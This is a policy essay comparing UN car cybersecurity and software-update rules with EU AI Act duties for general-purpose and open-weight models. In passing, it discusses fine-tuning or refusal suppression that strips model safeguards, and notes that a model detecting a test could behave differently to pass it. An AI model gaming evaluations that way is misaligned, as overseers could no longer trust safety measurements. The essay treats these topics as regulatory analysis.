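The mitigations in the annex are very general. The same sentence about access control covers mileage, brake settings, battery charging and the copying of the manufacturer's software. A simple password and a dedicated security chip are both forms of access control, and the annex does not state how long either must resist attack or against whom. Cryptography is a partial exception, since manufacturers must follow consensus standards or justify departing from them.

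This vagueness is reasonable, because a detailed list of defences would go out of date and a lorry needs different ones from a small car. If a listed mitigation is not sufficient for a risk, the manufacturer has to find another that is, so it can't justify a weak lock just by pointing to the annex. But R155 leaves the decision about what is sufficient first to the manufacturer and then to the authority.

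R155's annex does not treat owners as a separate kind of adversary. The regulation defines risk to include harm to "the organization" as well as to an individual, and it lists product piracy among the threats. A manufacturer can therefore use its risk assessment to justify locks that protect its business as well as locks that protect drivers. R155 leaves it to other laws to determine authorised parties' rights to access the vehicle's systems.

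### Application dates and the models withdrawn in 2024

The EU phased the rule in, applying it to new vehicle types from 6 July 2022 and to already approved types from 7 July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. Cars built in small series got two more years, until July 2024 for new types and July 2026 for existing ones.

The second date was harder to meet because it applied to cars designed long before the rule existed. R155 made some allowance for types first approved before July 2024. If a manufacturer could not have developed such a car under a certified CSMS, it could instead show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity during development. It could also substitute another mitigation where a listed one was technically impossible.

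Some manufacturers stopped selling the cars in Europe instead. In April 2024, *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models* (Hogg, 2024) listed the Volkswagen Up, the Volkswagen Transporter T6.1 van and Porsche's 718 Cayman and Boxster among the models being dropped. S&P Global Mobility checked such reports in July 2024. Of nine vehicles that the press had widely cited, it attributed only five to the rule: the Porsche Boxster, 718 Cayman and petrol Macan, and the Audi R8 and TT. Neither Volkswagen was among them. S&P added that the Macan was the only one that its maker had officially retired because of R155.

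Manufacturers withdrew these cars mostly because of the cost of compliance. S&P estimated that making an existing model comply could easily cost more than $1 million, even for a very small car with few features. That is little for a model that will sell in large numbers for several more years, but a lot for a sports car near the end of production. S&P also pointed out that sales could continue in regions outside Europe without the rule. The withdrawals therefore show that the rule was strict enough for a manufacturer to prefer losing the sales to doing the work, not that these five cars were easier to hack than others.

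### Are approved cars harder to attack?

R155 followed a series of well-publicised hacks. According to S&P, somebody in Australia remotely controlled a Nissan Leaf in the north of England, and in 2016 a laboratory of the Chinese company Tencent hacked Tesla models. S&P says the rule was designed to make such incidents rarer, but there is little public evidence on whether it has.

A convincing study would give equally skilled teams the same time and budget to attack cars designed before and after the rule. Counting reported incidents would be less reliable, because newer cars have more connections to attack and more researchers looking at them. R155 requires manufacturers to tell authorities about new attacks every year, which produces some useful data, but it does not require anyone to publish the reports.

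The available studies mostly concern how manufacturers test. *A Global Survey of Standardization and Industry Practices of Automotive Cybersecurity Validation* (Roberts, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2023) reviewed standards and questioned industry groups. It found that R155 and its companion engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434, focus on managing risk during development, which leaves a gap in knowledge about the testing they prescribe. Companies partly filled that gap with penetration-testing methods from office IT, in which hired experts try to break in. Such testing can find real flaws, but different testers look in different places, so it is hard to compare one company's pass with another's.

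*Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) examined the mobile-phone link in Tesla vehicles and found that an attacker could capture a car's subscriber identity and make the car connect to a false base station. The paper matches each weakness to a requirement of R155 and argues that the weaknesses raise concerns about compliance. The attacker must be near the car and prepare carefully, and the core driving functions may not depend on the link. Weaknesses in one manufacturer's cars can't show whether approval works in general, but they suggest that approved cars can still have flaws that outsiders can find. The paper also reports that many vehicles are hard to test because they give independent researchers little or no control over the mobile connection.

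### An audit of processes

The Vehicle Certification Agency calls R155 "audit based" and very different from conventional vehicle regulations. Assessors mostly read a company's documents and interview its staff, rather than measuring something physical such as braking distance.

In *Methods and criteria*, for example, Italy's transport ministry (2022) has its assessors score each checklist item 0, 1 or 2. A company passes the CSMS audit if it averages at least 1.7 and has no zeros, so it could score 1 on up to 30 percent of the items and still pass. An average between 1.4 and 1.7 leads to corrections and one further audit. The vehicle assessment has the same pass mark but no intermediate result, and the car must also do well in repeated physical tests.

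The ministry allows up to five days for the audit at the company and two days for repeating tests on the vehicle. Three specialists do the work, or two if one is qualified for two roles. Outside experts normally help with the vehicle tests. These arrangements are sensible for checking whether a company has a working security department, but two days of tests can cover only a small part of a modern car's software, and an attacker may have months to search it for weaknesses.

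The great advantage of a process audit is that it prepares the manufacturer for attacks nobody has thought of yet. How much this helps depends on how quickly the manufacturer acts. R155 requires manufacturers to deal with threats that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe" but doesn't specify a number of days. A flaw in a braking system deserves a shorter deadline than a flaw in a music player, but without any figures an authority will find it difficult to prove that a manufacturer has been too slow.

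R155 also contains little about customers who run fleets. Britain pointed out in 2026 that the regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but the operator of an automated taxi service is a customer. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, someone who attacked such an operator could send unauthorised requests to the vehicles. Britain proposed that manufacturers identify these risks and tell operators which minimum security controls to use.

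### Disagreements between approval authorities

Since countries accept one another's approvals, a lenient authority in one country can affect drivers in all the others. Roberts and colleagues found that countries were applying R155 differently, depending on their regulatory culture and earlier approach to vehicles. To limit such differences, R155 requires an authority to upload its method to a shared database, including the minimum performance it will accept, before first granting an approval under that method. Other authorities can comment, and a UN working party can settle disputes by issuing an interpretation that binds every authority.

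In 2023 the UN forum responsible for vehicle rules clarified that authorities could recognise each other's CSMS certificates, so one country's authority could certify the company while another's approved the car, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023). Germany asked for the opposite in March 2026, having found a case where this split caused problems for assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026). In May, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Britain joined Germany in proposing that an authority must refuse approval unless it had issued the certificate itself. The proposal applied the same principle to UN Regulation No. 156, the companion rule on software updates.

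Carmakers and suppliers objected. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EV and Hydrogen Fuel-Cell Vehicle Retrofits*, they pointed out that a CSMS covers a manufacturer's whole organisation and that manufacturers typically use several authorities for their vehicles. A single-authority rule could therefore force a company to have the same system certified several times. In June their associations suggested sharing information instead. Under their plan, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a second authority could ask for details of the CSMS, refuse approval if it did not get enough, and receive the yearly reports.

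An authority that approves a car without seeing how the company works must trust another authority's judgement, and it may not be clear which of them should act when something goes wrong. But repeating the audit in every country would be expensive and might add little. A specialist task force discussed the proposal on 3 September 2026 without reaching consensus. Later that month its parent working party adopted an amended version, and GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for the final vote.

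### Duties after production ends

Formally, a manufacturer's duties last until no vehicle of the type is still in operation. A few owners may keep a car running for decades, so nobody can know the end date in advance.

The German carmakers' association (VDA, 2025) argues in *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)* that this is impossible in practice. Defending against future attacks may require stronger hardware than the car contains, and manufacturers can't fit it after production. Software and tool suppliers and open-source projects also usually offer security support for only a limited time. The VDA wants each manufacturer to set an end date for active support, with different periods for different parts of the vehicle. After that date, the manufacturer would only have to watch for problems passively, under its general duty to monitor its products.

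The VDA represents the companies that would save money, but its technical argument is reasonable. Its proposal is weak because the manufacturer would choose when support ends, while the owner would be left with an unprotected car. The UN's interpretation document for R155 already allows a middle course, in which the manufacturer plans how support will end and may disconnect functions that the law does not require. Disconnecting a fifteen-year-old car from the internet, for example, makes it less convenient but harder to attack remotely.

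Even the present duty may be difficult to enforce, because a manufacturer that has stopped making the car, or has closed down, has little or nothing to lose if its approval is withdrawn. GlobalAutoRegs' *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production* reports that in May 2026 Germany asked the working party what legal basis there was for obligations that continue after production, which authority they concern, and what would happen to vehicle safety if a manufacturer closed down.

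### The EU's rules for the most capable AI models

The nearest AI equivalent to R155 is the part of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, that covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will.

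Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by testing them as an adversary would. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. Developers who release open-weight models under free licences are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

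A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. This chapter resembles R155 in several respects. The developer writes a framework describing how it will manage risks and how much risk it will accept, much as a carmaker documents its CSMS. For each model, it then assesses four named dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer also has to use independent outside evaluators unless, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

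Unlike a carmaker, an AI developer decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable and can release a model without prior approval from the Commission's AI Office. It sends the office a report by the time it releases the model, or in some cases up to 15 working days later.

The Commission's powers apply after a model is released. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, running its own evaluation of the model, requiring the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fining the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The code is more exact than R155 about incidents, requiring developers to make a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

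### Whether the AI rules require tamper resistance

The Act does not set a level of tamper resistance for open weights or prescribe a test for it. The code comes closest, since under it safety measures should be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and developers should take account of how they will release the model. A developer that publishes weights should therefore consider what happens when somebody fine-tunes them. The code's examples of possible measures include filtering the training data and holding back the weights at first.

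In principle this could be demanding. If a model's risk is acceptable only because of a safeguard that fine-tuning removes, the risk is not acceptable once the weights are public, and under the code the developer should not go ahead. In practice, the developer decides how much robustness is enough, as a carmaker decides which form of access control is appropriate. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences withstand several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Neither the Act nor the code specifies whether that would be enough for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

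The code's duty to keep a model secure does not help here. It protects the weights from theft and unauthorised release, and it ends when the developer makes them available for download. This is logical, because weights that anyone may download don't need protection from theft. But it means that the part of the rules most like a car's locks stops applying to open-weight models just when tampering becomes easiest.

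### The case for and against approval before release

The best argument for requiring approval before release is that the developer of an open-weight model fully controls it only until publication. The Commission could order a withdrawal after that, but it could not recall the copies already downloaded, so a check at that stage would come too late.

R155 also shows that companies take a condition of sale seriously. Carmakers dropped models because of it and, according to S&P, are redesigning others to make them easier to update. Approval does not have to be slow. The time limits in Italy's method total 21 days for the company audit and 17 for a vehicle type, although manufacturers take much longer to prepare the evidence. The rule that an authority must refuse approval when it lacks information would also be useful for AI, because a developer knows far more about its model than any official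 does.

However, approval is only as reliable as the test behind it. R155 can rely on an audit of processes because the manufacturer will still be able to repair what the audit missed. An open-weight developer can't repair copies that others have downloaded, so an authority would have to judge the weights themselves, and researchers do not yet agree on how to measure their resistance to tampering. A model that detects a test could also pass it by behaving differently than it would in normal use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in official emissions tests.

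Approval rules are also harder to enforce across borders for models than for cars. A Porsche that is legal only outside Europe mostly stays there because its owner would have to register it, but anyone in Europe can download a model from a developer who never applied for approval. A strict European rule might therefore keep careful developers from publishing while the least careful developers' models remain available. It would also deprive researchers and small companies of models they use for good purposes, and small developers would find the application cost hardest to bear. The EU gave makers of small-series cars extra time under R155, but a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

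These objections apply most strongly to a general licence for AI models, and a narrower requirement would avoid some of them. Before publishing the weights of a very capable model, a developer could be required to show an authority what the model can do after a well-funded outside team has tried to remove its safeguards. The authority would then assess the model that attackers are likely to end up with, and would give credit only for safeguards that survived. This would not stop unapproved models from abroad, and the outside team might miss an attack that someone discovers later. But the authority would have a measurement of the product instead of a promise about the developer's processes, and would have it before publication, while the result could still change the decision to publish.

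## Who answers for a converted vehicle or a fine-tuned model

Approval before release covers a product as its first maker sells it. Many vans and AI models then go to a second company, which changes them and sells or publishes the result as its own. UN rule-makers spent much of 2026 working out when such a company needs its own cybersecurity approval. In 2025, the European Commission answered a similar question for AI models with a threshold based on computing. The threshold excludes nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model, including people who do it to remove safeguards.

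### Multi-stage approval

Most ambulances and camper vans begin as ordinary vans. One manufacturer builds the base vehicle, sometimes only a cab and chassis, and gets type approval for it. A second firm, the converter, adds the bodywork, beds or medical equipment and gets approval for the completed vehicle. Under this multi-stage procedure, the converter can rely on the first approval for whatever it doesn't change. For example, it doesn't need a new brake approval if it leaves the brakes alone and keeps the vehicle within the permitted weight.

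R155 covers these vehicles too. The Vehicle Certification Agency lists motor caravans, ambulances, hearses, armoured vehicles, wheelchair-accessible vehicles and mobile cranes among those in scope. In the EU, their makers had the same two extra years to comply as makers of small-series cars.

Cybersecurity is harder to divide between two firms than braking is. UNECE's text defines a vehicle type partly by the essential aspects of its electronic architecture and external interfaces, so a converter that adds a computer or a wireless connection may have created a new type. The converter then needs its own certified cyber security management system (CSMS) and a risk assessment of the whole vehicle. An ambulance builder knows the sirens and monitors it installs, but it may know very little about the van's internal network because the van's maker treats the documents describing it as confidential.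 The builder's application may then fail for lack of information.

Under R155, a manufacturer or its suppliers must give the authority enough information for its checks, and the authority treats that information as confidential to protect trade secrets. But the provisions on suppliers are written for companies that work under contract for the applicant. A large van maker does not work for a small workshop that buys its vans, and it has little reason to spend time on the workshop's paperwork.

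Electric retrofits, in which a firm replaces a car's engine with an electric motor and battery, make the problem worse because they change so much of the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *EV/HFCV retrofit systems* (2026) summarises a position paper from RME, a body that speaks for retrofitters. The paper said that retrofitters have no access to manufacturers' data and should answer only for the parts they add or modify. For a car without R155 approval, RME wanted to require only a file on the new system's risks, with no laboratory tests. For an approved car, the authority would decide whether tests were necessary. RME also asked for a two-year delay.

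Its position is partly fair, since a retrofitter can hardly vouch for a brake computer it has never been allowed to examine. But a secure motor controller and a secure car can still be insecure together if the controller gives an intruder a new way to send messages to the brakes. If the retrofitter answers only for the controller and the original maker only for the car it sold, nobody answers for the connection. In April 2026, the UN group drafting a retrofit regulation discussed a stricter principle, that a conversion must not reduce cybersecurity compared with R155's requirements, with different treatment for base vehicles that never had R155 approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EV/HFCV Retrofit Systems*. The group planned to present a draft in October 2026 and expected adoption in the first half of 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EV/HFCV Retrofit informal group status report to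 WP.29*.

### The UN proposals of 2026

Japan and Britain had organised workshops on multi-stage vehicles by June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report from the GRVA Workshop on UN R155 implementation*. At another workshop in January 2026, France presented a paper proposing criteria for converters to tell whether their vehicles needed a more detailed security review. GlobalAutoRegs describes the paper's aim but not the criteria.

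The workshops led to a draft amendment with two exemptions. In the May version, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, a converter can install equipment without further assessment if the equipment itself poses negligible cyber risk, connects only through an approved interface and does not interfere with the CSMS. The other exempts standard domestic, business or industrial equipment that takes only power from the vehicle. A camper van's refrigerator would normally qualify if the converter has not modified it and it meets any cybersecurity rules for refrigerators. The converter must list the exempted equipment in its application.

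For everything else, new guidance would require a new approval after a conversion unless the converter provides clear evidence that the original one remains valid. An April draft, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists examples of changes that matter for cybersecurity, including adding electrical or electronic systems, connecting to an interface inappropriately and altering the protection of the wiring. The approval authority decides whether a change is relevant. As evidence, it expects a description of what the new equipment does, how it connects, what software has changed and whether the converter followed the original maker's instructions. Such instructions partly solve the problem of missing documents, because a van maker can explain how to connect equipment safely without revealing its whole security design.

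Britain worked on the same guidance and also proposed approving equipment separately from vehicles. Its first version covered both components, which can have an approval independent of any vehicle, and separate technical units, which have one only in relation to specified vehicle types. The maker of an ambulance's control panel, say, could then obtain one approval and sell the panel to many converters. A British paper of July 2026 sorted modifications into four cases, as GlobalAutoRegs reports:

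1. Components with negligible risk, or non-automotive devices that are relevant to cybersecurity.
2. Automotive devices that already have approval under specific rules. The converter would need approval for the installation, and the vehicle type would need a new approval.
3. Devices without such an approval, and devices that control vehicle functions. These would need approval as a component or separate technical unit.
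4. Invasive modifications and complex interactions that the other cases do not cover.

By late August Britain had dropped separate technical units as a first step. It limited the plan to components that only draw power or read data through approved existing interfaces. This excludes devices that send commands to the vehicle, which a converter would find hardest to assess alone.

In September 2026 the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles adopted the exemptions and an amended version of the guidance. Final decisions on both are due in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The plan is for one authority to issue both a manufacturer's CSMS certificate and its vehicle approvals, but under the guidance a converter that applies for its own approval may use a different authority from the original maker's. Component approval remains unresolved. In November the Japanese testing laboratory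 NTSEL asked whether the component's maker or the vehicle's manufacturer would need the CSMS certificate for installing an approved component.

### The Commission's one-third rule

The AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, broadly the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that, according to the Act's introductory text, someone can fine-tune such a model into a new one. A downstream modifier can therefore become a provider too. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes that it does if the modification used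 more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this will happen only "in exceptional circumstances". Even then, the modifier has to document only its changes and its new training data. Those are the ordinary duties, and the guidelines deal separately with modifiers who become providers of models with systemic risk. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

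The threshold applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result is always part of the same model's lifecycle, not a new model. The provider's existing duties therefore cover even a small fine-tuning run, while an outsider could make the same change to the published weights and have no duties as a provider.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the main changes, none of which concerns the one-third rule.

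### A worked example

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens of training text. The 6 is there because each token requires about two operations per weight to run the model and about four more to calculate the corrections.

Suppose that someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. This takes

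6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If the original developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵, which is about 2.4 million times what the fine-tuning took. To reach it with the same model, the modifier would have to train on about 24 trillion tokens.

Model size makes little difference to this result because both runs involve the same weights, so N cancels out. In effect, a modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. If the developer had trained this model on 15 trillion tokens, a more ordinary amount, the threshold would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, still 500,000 times the compute of the fine-tuning run.

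Adding dangerous knowledge also falls far below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues would have needed about 600 times as much text as they used to teach their filtered models the missing biology to reach a third of the original training data. Kuo and colleagues suppressed a model's refusals without fine-tuning it, so they did no training that would count toward the threshold.

### Why the Commission chose computing

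The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Many companies have to work out whether the rules apply to them, so the criterion should be simple to check. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, which a provider can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but the most suitable approach at present, and is looking for alternatives that small companies could use with relative ease.

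The Commission's rule for modifications is also meant to protect innovation. Thousands of companies adapt existing models, and the Commission did not want a firm that fine-tunes a chatbot for its customers to take on the duties of the firm that built it. The rule is a sensible test of whether somebody has made a substantially new model, because a large gain in general ability usually takes a lot of further training. A modifier also knows before starting whether it will cross the threshold.

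Removing a safeguard can make a model much more dangerous without making it more capable. The guidelines' underlying criterion of systemic risk could in principle cover this, since the Commission can assess cases individually. But a modifier who checks the published threshold will conclude that nothing is required, and the Commission's FAQ encourages that reading.

### Size of change or protected function

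Under the UN drafts, whether a conversion needs a new cybersecurity approval depends little on its size and more on where it connects to the vehicle's network. A converter can rebuild a van's whole interior without affecting its approval, but a matchbox-sized device may require a new one if it connects to the wrong part of the network. The table applies both kinds of test to AI models.

| Modification | More than a third of original computing? | Protected function affected? |
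|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten harmful answers | No | Yes |
| Suppressing refusals without training | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on harmless customer-service transcripts | No | Possibly, by accident |
| Very long further training on medical texts, with refusals intact | Yes | No |

A test based on function gives better results in the first two rows, but it is harder to apply. A converter can show on a wiring diagram that a refrigerator connects only to the power supply. No such diagram exists for a model's refusals, so the modifier would have to compare the model's responses to the same harmful requests before and after the change. This is inexpensive for a single firm. However, harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a strict rule would catch many companies that meant no harm, and regulators would have to decide how much weakening to tolerate.

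Someone who modifies a model would also lack some of the original developer's evidence, much as a vehicle converter lacks the carmaker's. Developers have good reason to keep their most sensitive tests private, such as tests of whether a model can help with a biological weapon. But anyone who modifies an open-weight model has all its weights and can examine its behaviour directly, whereas a converter may be unable to read the software in a van's computers.

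Tests that depend on the technical form of a change also give firms a reason to choose a different form. Under the AI Act's separate rule for high-risk AI systems, a company that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the provider's duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a company might steer a model with prompts rather than fine-tune it so it can argue that the modification was not substantial, even when the effect is the same. A test based on the effect of the change would remove that option.

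The UN approach would probably work best for AI if applied narrowly. Regulators could require a new safety assessment when a company publishes a modified version of a model with systemic risk, unless the company shows that the original safeguards still work. They could exempt common changes that rarely weaken refusals, as the UN drafts exempt refrigerators, once there is enough evidence to identify them.

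The EU has already adopted one rule that depends on what a system can do. The omnibus bans placing an AI system on the market if its purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or if it lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent this. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban would seem to cover a firm that removed such protections from an image generator and sold it as an app, however little computing the firm had used. But the ban applies to AI systems, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* argues that the Act does not clearly separate a system from a model, so it may be unclear whether the ban covers a file of altered weights on its own.

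### Modifiers who never apply

Both kinds of test assume that the modifier will come forward. An ambulance builder does, because it can't sell its vehicles to a health service without approval. GlobalAutoRegs reports that under a version of the draft retrofit regulation by CITA, an association of vehicle inspection bodies, only authorised installers could carry out conversions, and the application would have to describe a conversion plate. An inspector who finds an electric motor in an old diesel car could then look for the plate. Owners who convert their cars illegally bypass this process, but their cars still have number plates.

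Someone can upload a model stripped of its safeguards under an invented name without needing customers, registration or approval, so neither a lower threshold nor a better-designed test would reach them.

One response is to put the duty on the original developer instead. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists options such as requiring developers to prevent fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards, or to refuse access to customers who have broken the rules before. These could work for a hosted model, whose provider runs the fine-tuning and knows who ordered it. Developers of open-weight models would have to meet such a duty before publishing the weights.

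## Signed software updates and hardware locks

Many modern cars make it difficult to run software altered without permission, because their computers run only software with the manufacturer's digital signature. AI developers have begun to sign their models too, but an ordinary computer will run a model whether or not it has a valid signature.

### The Jeep recall

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could remotely take control of a standard 2014 Jeep Cherokee through its Uconnect entertainment system. They could change its speed and operate the brakes, transmission and windscreen wipers. Researchers had been sending commands to cars' internal networks since 2010, but critics objected that an attacker would need close physical access. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes the Jeep attack,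 which did not require that access.

*Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) put the resulting recall at roughly 1.4 million vehicles. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no attack other than the researchers' own. The mobile carrier Sprint also blocked the route into the cars on its network, according to Fractional CISO's *The Groundbreaking 2015 Jeep Hack Changed Automotive Cybersecurity*. The block contained the danger before owners had installed anything. The lasting repair took longer because Fiat Chrysler had to get new software into each car, partly by posting USB sticks to owners.

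The researchers got from the entertainment system to the brakes by replacing the software on a chip that linked the two. The chip accepted the replacement without checking who had made it. A signature check would have made it much harder to reach the driving functions, though it would not have stopped the researchers from getting in over the phone network. Some manufacturers already signed their software by then, and after the recall it was hard for the others to argue that they didn't need to.

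### From a signature to a key in hardware

To sign a file, a manufacturer first calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. It combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature. The car holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them:

h = H(file)

s = Sign(secret key, h)

accept the file only if Verify(public key, h, s) is true

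A car's public key doesn't need to be secret, but an attacker who replaces it with their own can sign any software and the car will accept it. The manufacturer therefore has to store the public key, or its hash, where software can't overwrite it.

Secure boot repeats the signature check every time the computer starts, because a check at installation cannot detect later changes to the software. A small program written permanently into the chip runs first and verifies the signature on the next program, which verifies the one after that, until the whole system is running. If a check fails, the computer can refuse to start or fall back to an older copy. Every later check depends on that first program and the key it uses, so engineers call them the root of trust.

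Many electronic control units (ECUs) also hold secret keys, for example to prove their identity to the manufacturer or to decrypt software. A hardware security module, a protected area of the chip, can use such a key without revealing it to the rest of the unit. An intruder who takes over the unit's main software may be able to make the module use the key, but should not be able to copy it.

These locks work against owners as well as thieves. The owner has the car but not the manufacturer's secret key, so they can't produce software the car will accept.

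### UN Regulation No. 156

A valid signature on an update shows who made the software, but not whether the updated car still matches its type approval. UN Regulation No. 156 (R156) deals with both issues. It came into force in January 2021 alongside R155 (UN, 2021) and covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates.

The approval authority again assesses the company first. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system (SUMS), the processes it uses to issue and track updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, but existing vehicle approvals remain valid if it expires. Before each update, the manufacturer must identify the target vehicles and any systems that depend on the one it is changing, and confirm that the update is compatible with the vehicles' last known hardware and software.

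Under R156, the manufacturer must also determine whether the update affects anything that the authority approved. This includes checking whether it adds, alters or enables functions that were missing or switched off at approval, and whether the original test results still cover the vehicle. If a manufacturer changes how strongly the steering assistance responds, and the old steering tests no longer describe the car, it has to go back to the authority. A new navigation map would not normally affect the approval. In both cases the manufacturer must record the update's purpose, which systems the update may affect and whether it sought approval.

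The software identification number (RXSWIN) connects these records to individual cars. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to Regulation No. 79, on steering. The manufacturer keeps a register of every software version under each number, with hashes or similar data to verify them. When a change to that software requires an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must change the number. Inspectors can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port.

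However, a car with altered steering software could still report its old RXSWIN, and an inspector who checked only that number would miss the change. R156 therefore requires manufacturers to protect the numbers against unauthorised changes and to be able to check whether the software in a component matches its number.

The UN text is no more specific about security than R155's Annex 5. Manufacturers must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates to "reasonably prevent" their compromise, but the regulation does not require digital signatures. Its safety requirements are more specific. If a wireless update fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, and the update may start only if the car has enough power to finish it. The manufacturer must also be able to tell the user beforehand what the update is for and what it will change.

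According to the act on EUR-Lex, the EU made R156 part of whole-vehicle approval because an update can affect other approved systems. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) says the rule has applied since July 2022 to new types whose makers issue updates that affect approved characteristics after registration, and since July 2024 to new types generally. In July 2026 it began to apply to all new complete vehicles that receive such updates. Vehicles completed by a second firm have until July 2029. Britain's scheme started on 1 June 2026 with new types of complete and base vehicles, according to the VCA's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025).

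### Approvals for cars already on the road

R156 has been awkward to apply because type approval was designed for cars that had not yet been sold. Zastrow (2021), speaking for the carmaker Stellantis, described this problem when R156 was coming into force. Approval law covered the design and national registration law covered the individual car, but countries had not harmonised their rules on updates that affect the type approval of cars already registered.

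Officials and industry representatives met in Paris in November 2025 to discuss the difficulties. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) summarises the resulting action plan, which starts from the observation that manufacturers must show compliance at several points, not only when a vehicle reaches the market. The plan proposed a numbering system for approval extensions caused by software updates, a study of how updates affect existing approvals, and a review of the relevant parts of the 1958 Agreement.

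If braking rules become stricter in 2026, new cars must meet them, but a car approved under the 2023 rules may not have the hardware to do so. Its manufacturer still needs a lawful way to repair its braking software. A proposal to amend thirteen UN regulations would let manufacturers apply for approvals that distinguish software for registered cars from software for new ones. It would also clarify that, for approval purposes, production has not definitively ended while a manufacturer is still obtaining extensions for updates to older cars.

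The same proposal would write software identification into each of the regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) reports that OICA, the international association of carmakers, doubted in February 2026 that this would add much and warned of circular references between those rules and R156. The proposal was still pending in September, when the working party asked for further amendments to be circulated for its next session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026). Zastrow had also included this step in the list of open points five years earlier.

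The duty to check whether an update affects an approval would suit hosted AI models, whose providers change them often. Regulators could require a provider to decide before each update whether its earlier safety tests still cover the model, and to record its reasons. This would be a heavier burden for AI providers than for carmakers, who can usually tell which electronic control units an update touches. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the provider would have to repeat at least some safety tests after nearly every change to the weights.

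### How Uptane works

A simple signing system fails completely if someone steals the secret key. Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, is designed to limit the damage from a stolen key. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) explains that Uptane adapts The Update Framework, an earlier system for protecting software repositories, and that the framework's main principle is to divide duties among several roles.

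The Uptane standard requires two repositories. The Image repository holds the software files, called images, along with signed information about them. People control it and update it fairly rarely, so its signing keys can stay offline, where an intruder on the server can't reach them. The Director repository automatically decides which images each car should install, so its keys have to be online. A car's main update computer accepts an image only if the information from both repositories matches.

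Each repository divides the signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | What this helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The valid keys for all four roles and the number of signatures each role needs | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each image | Installation of altered software |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the Targets files released together | Mixing files that do not belong together |
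| Timestamp | The version and hash of the latest Snapshot file | Hiding the existence of a new update |

The number of signatures a role needs is its threshold. With three keys and a threshold of two, a thief who steals one key can't sign anything valid. If each key has a 1 percent chance of theft in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

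or about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. This benefit disappears if the company keeps all three keys in the same safe.

An update proceeds as follows:

1. The car's main update computer, called the Primary, sends the Director a signed list of the software installed in its ECUs.
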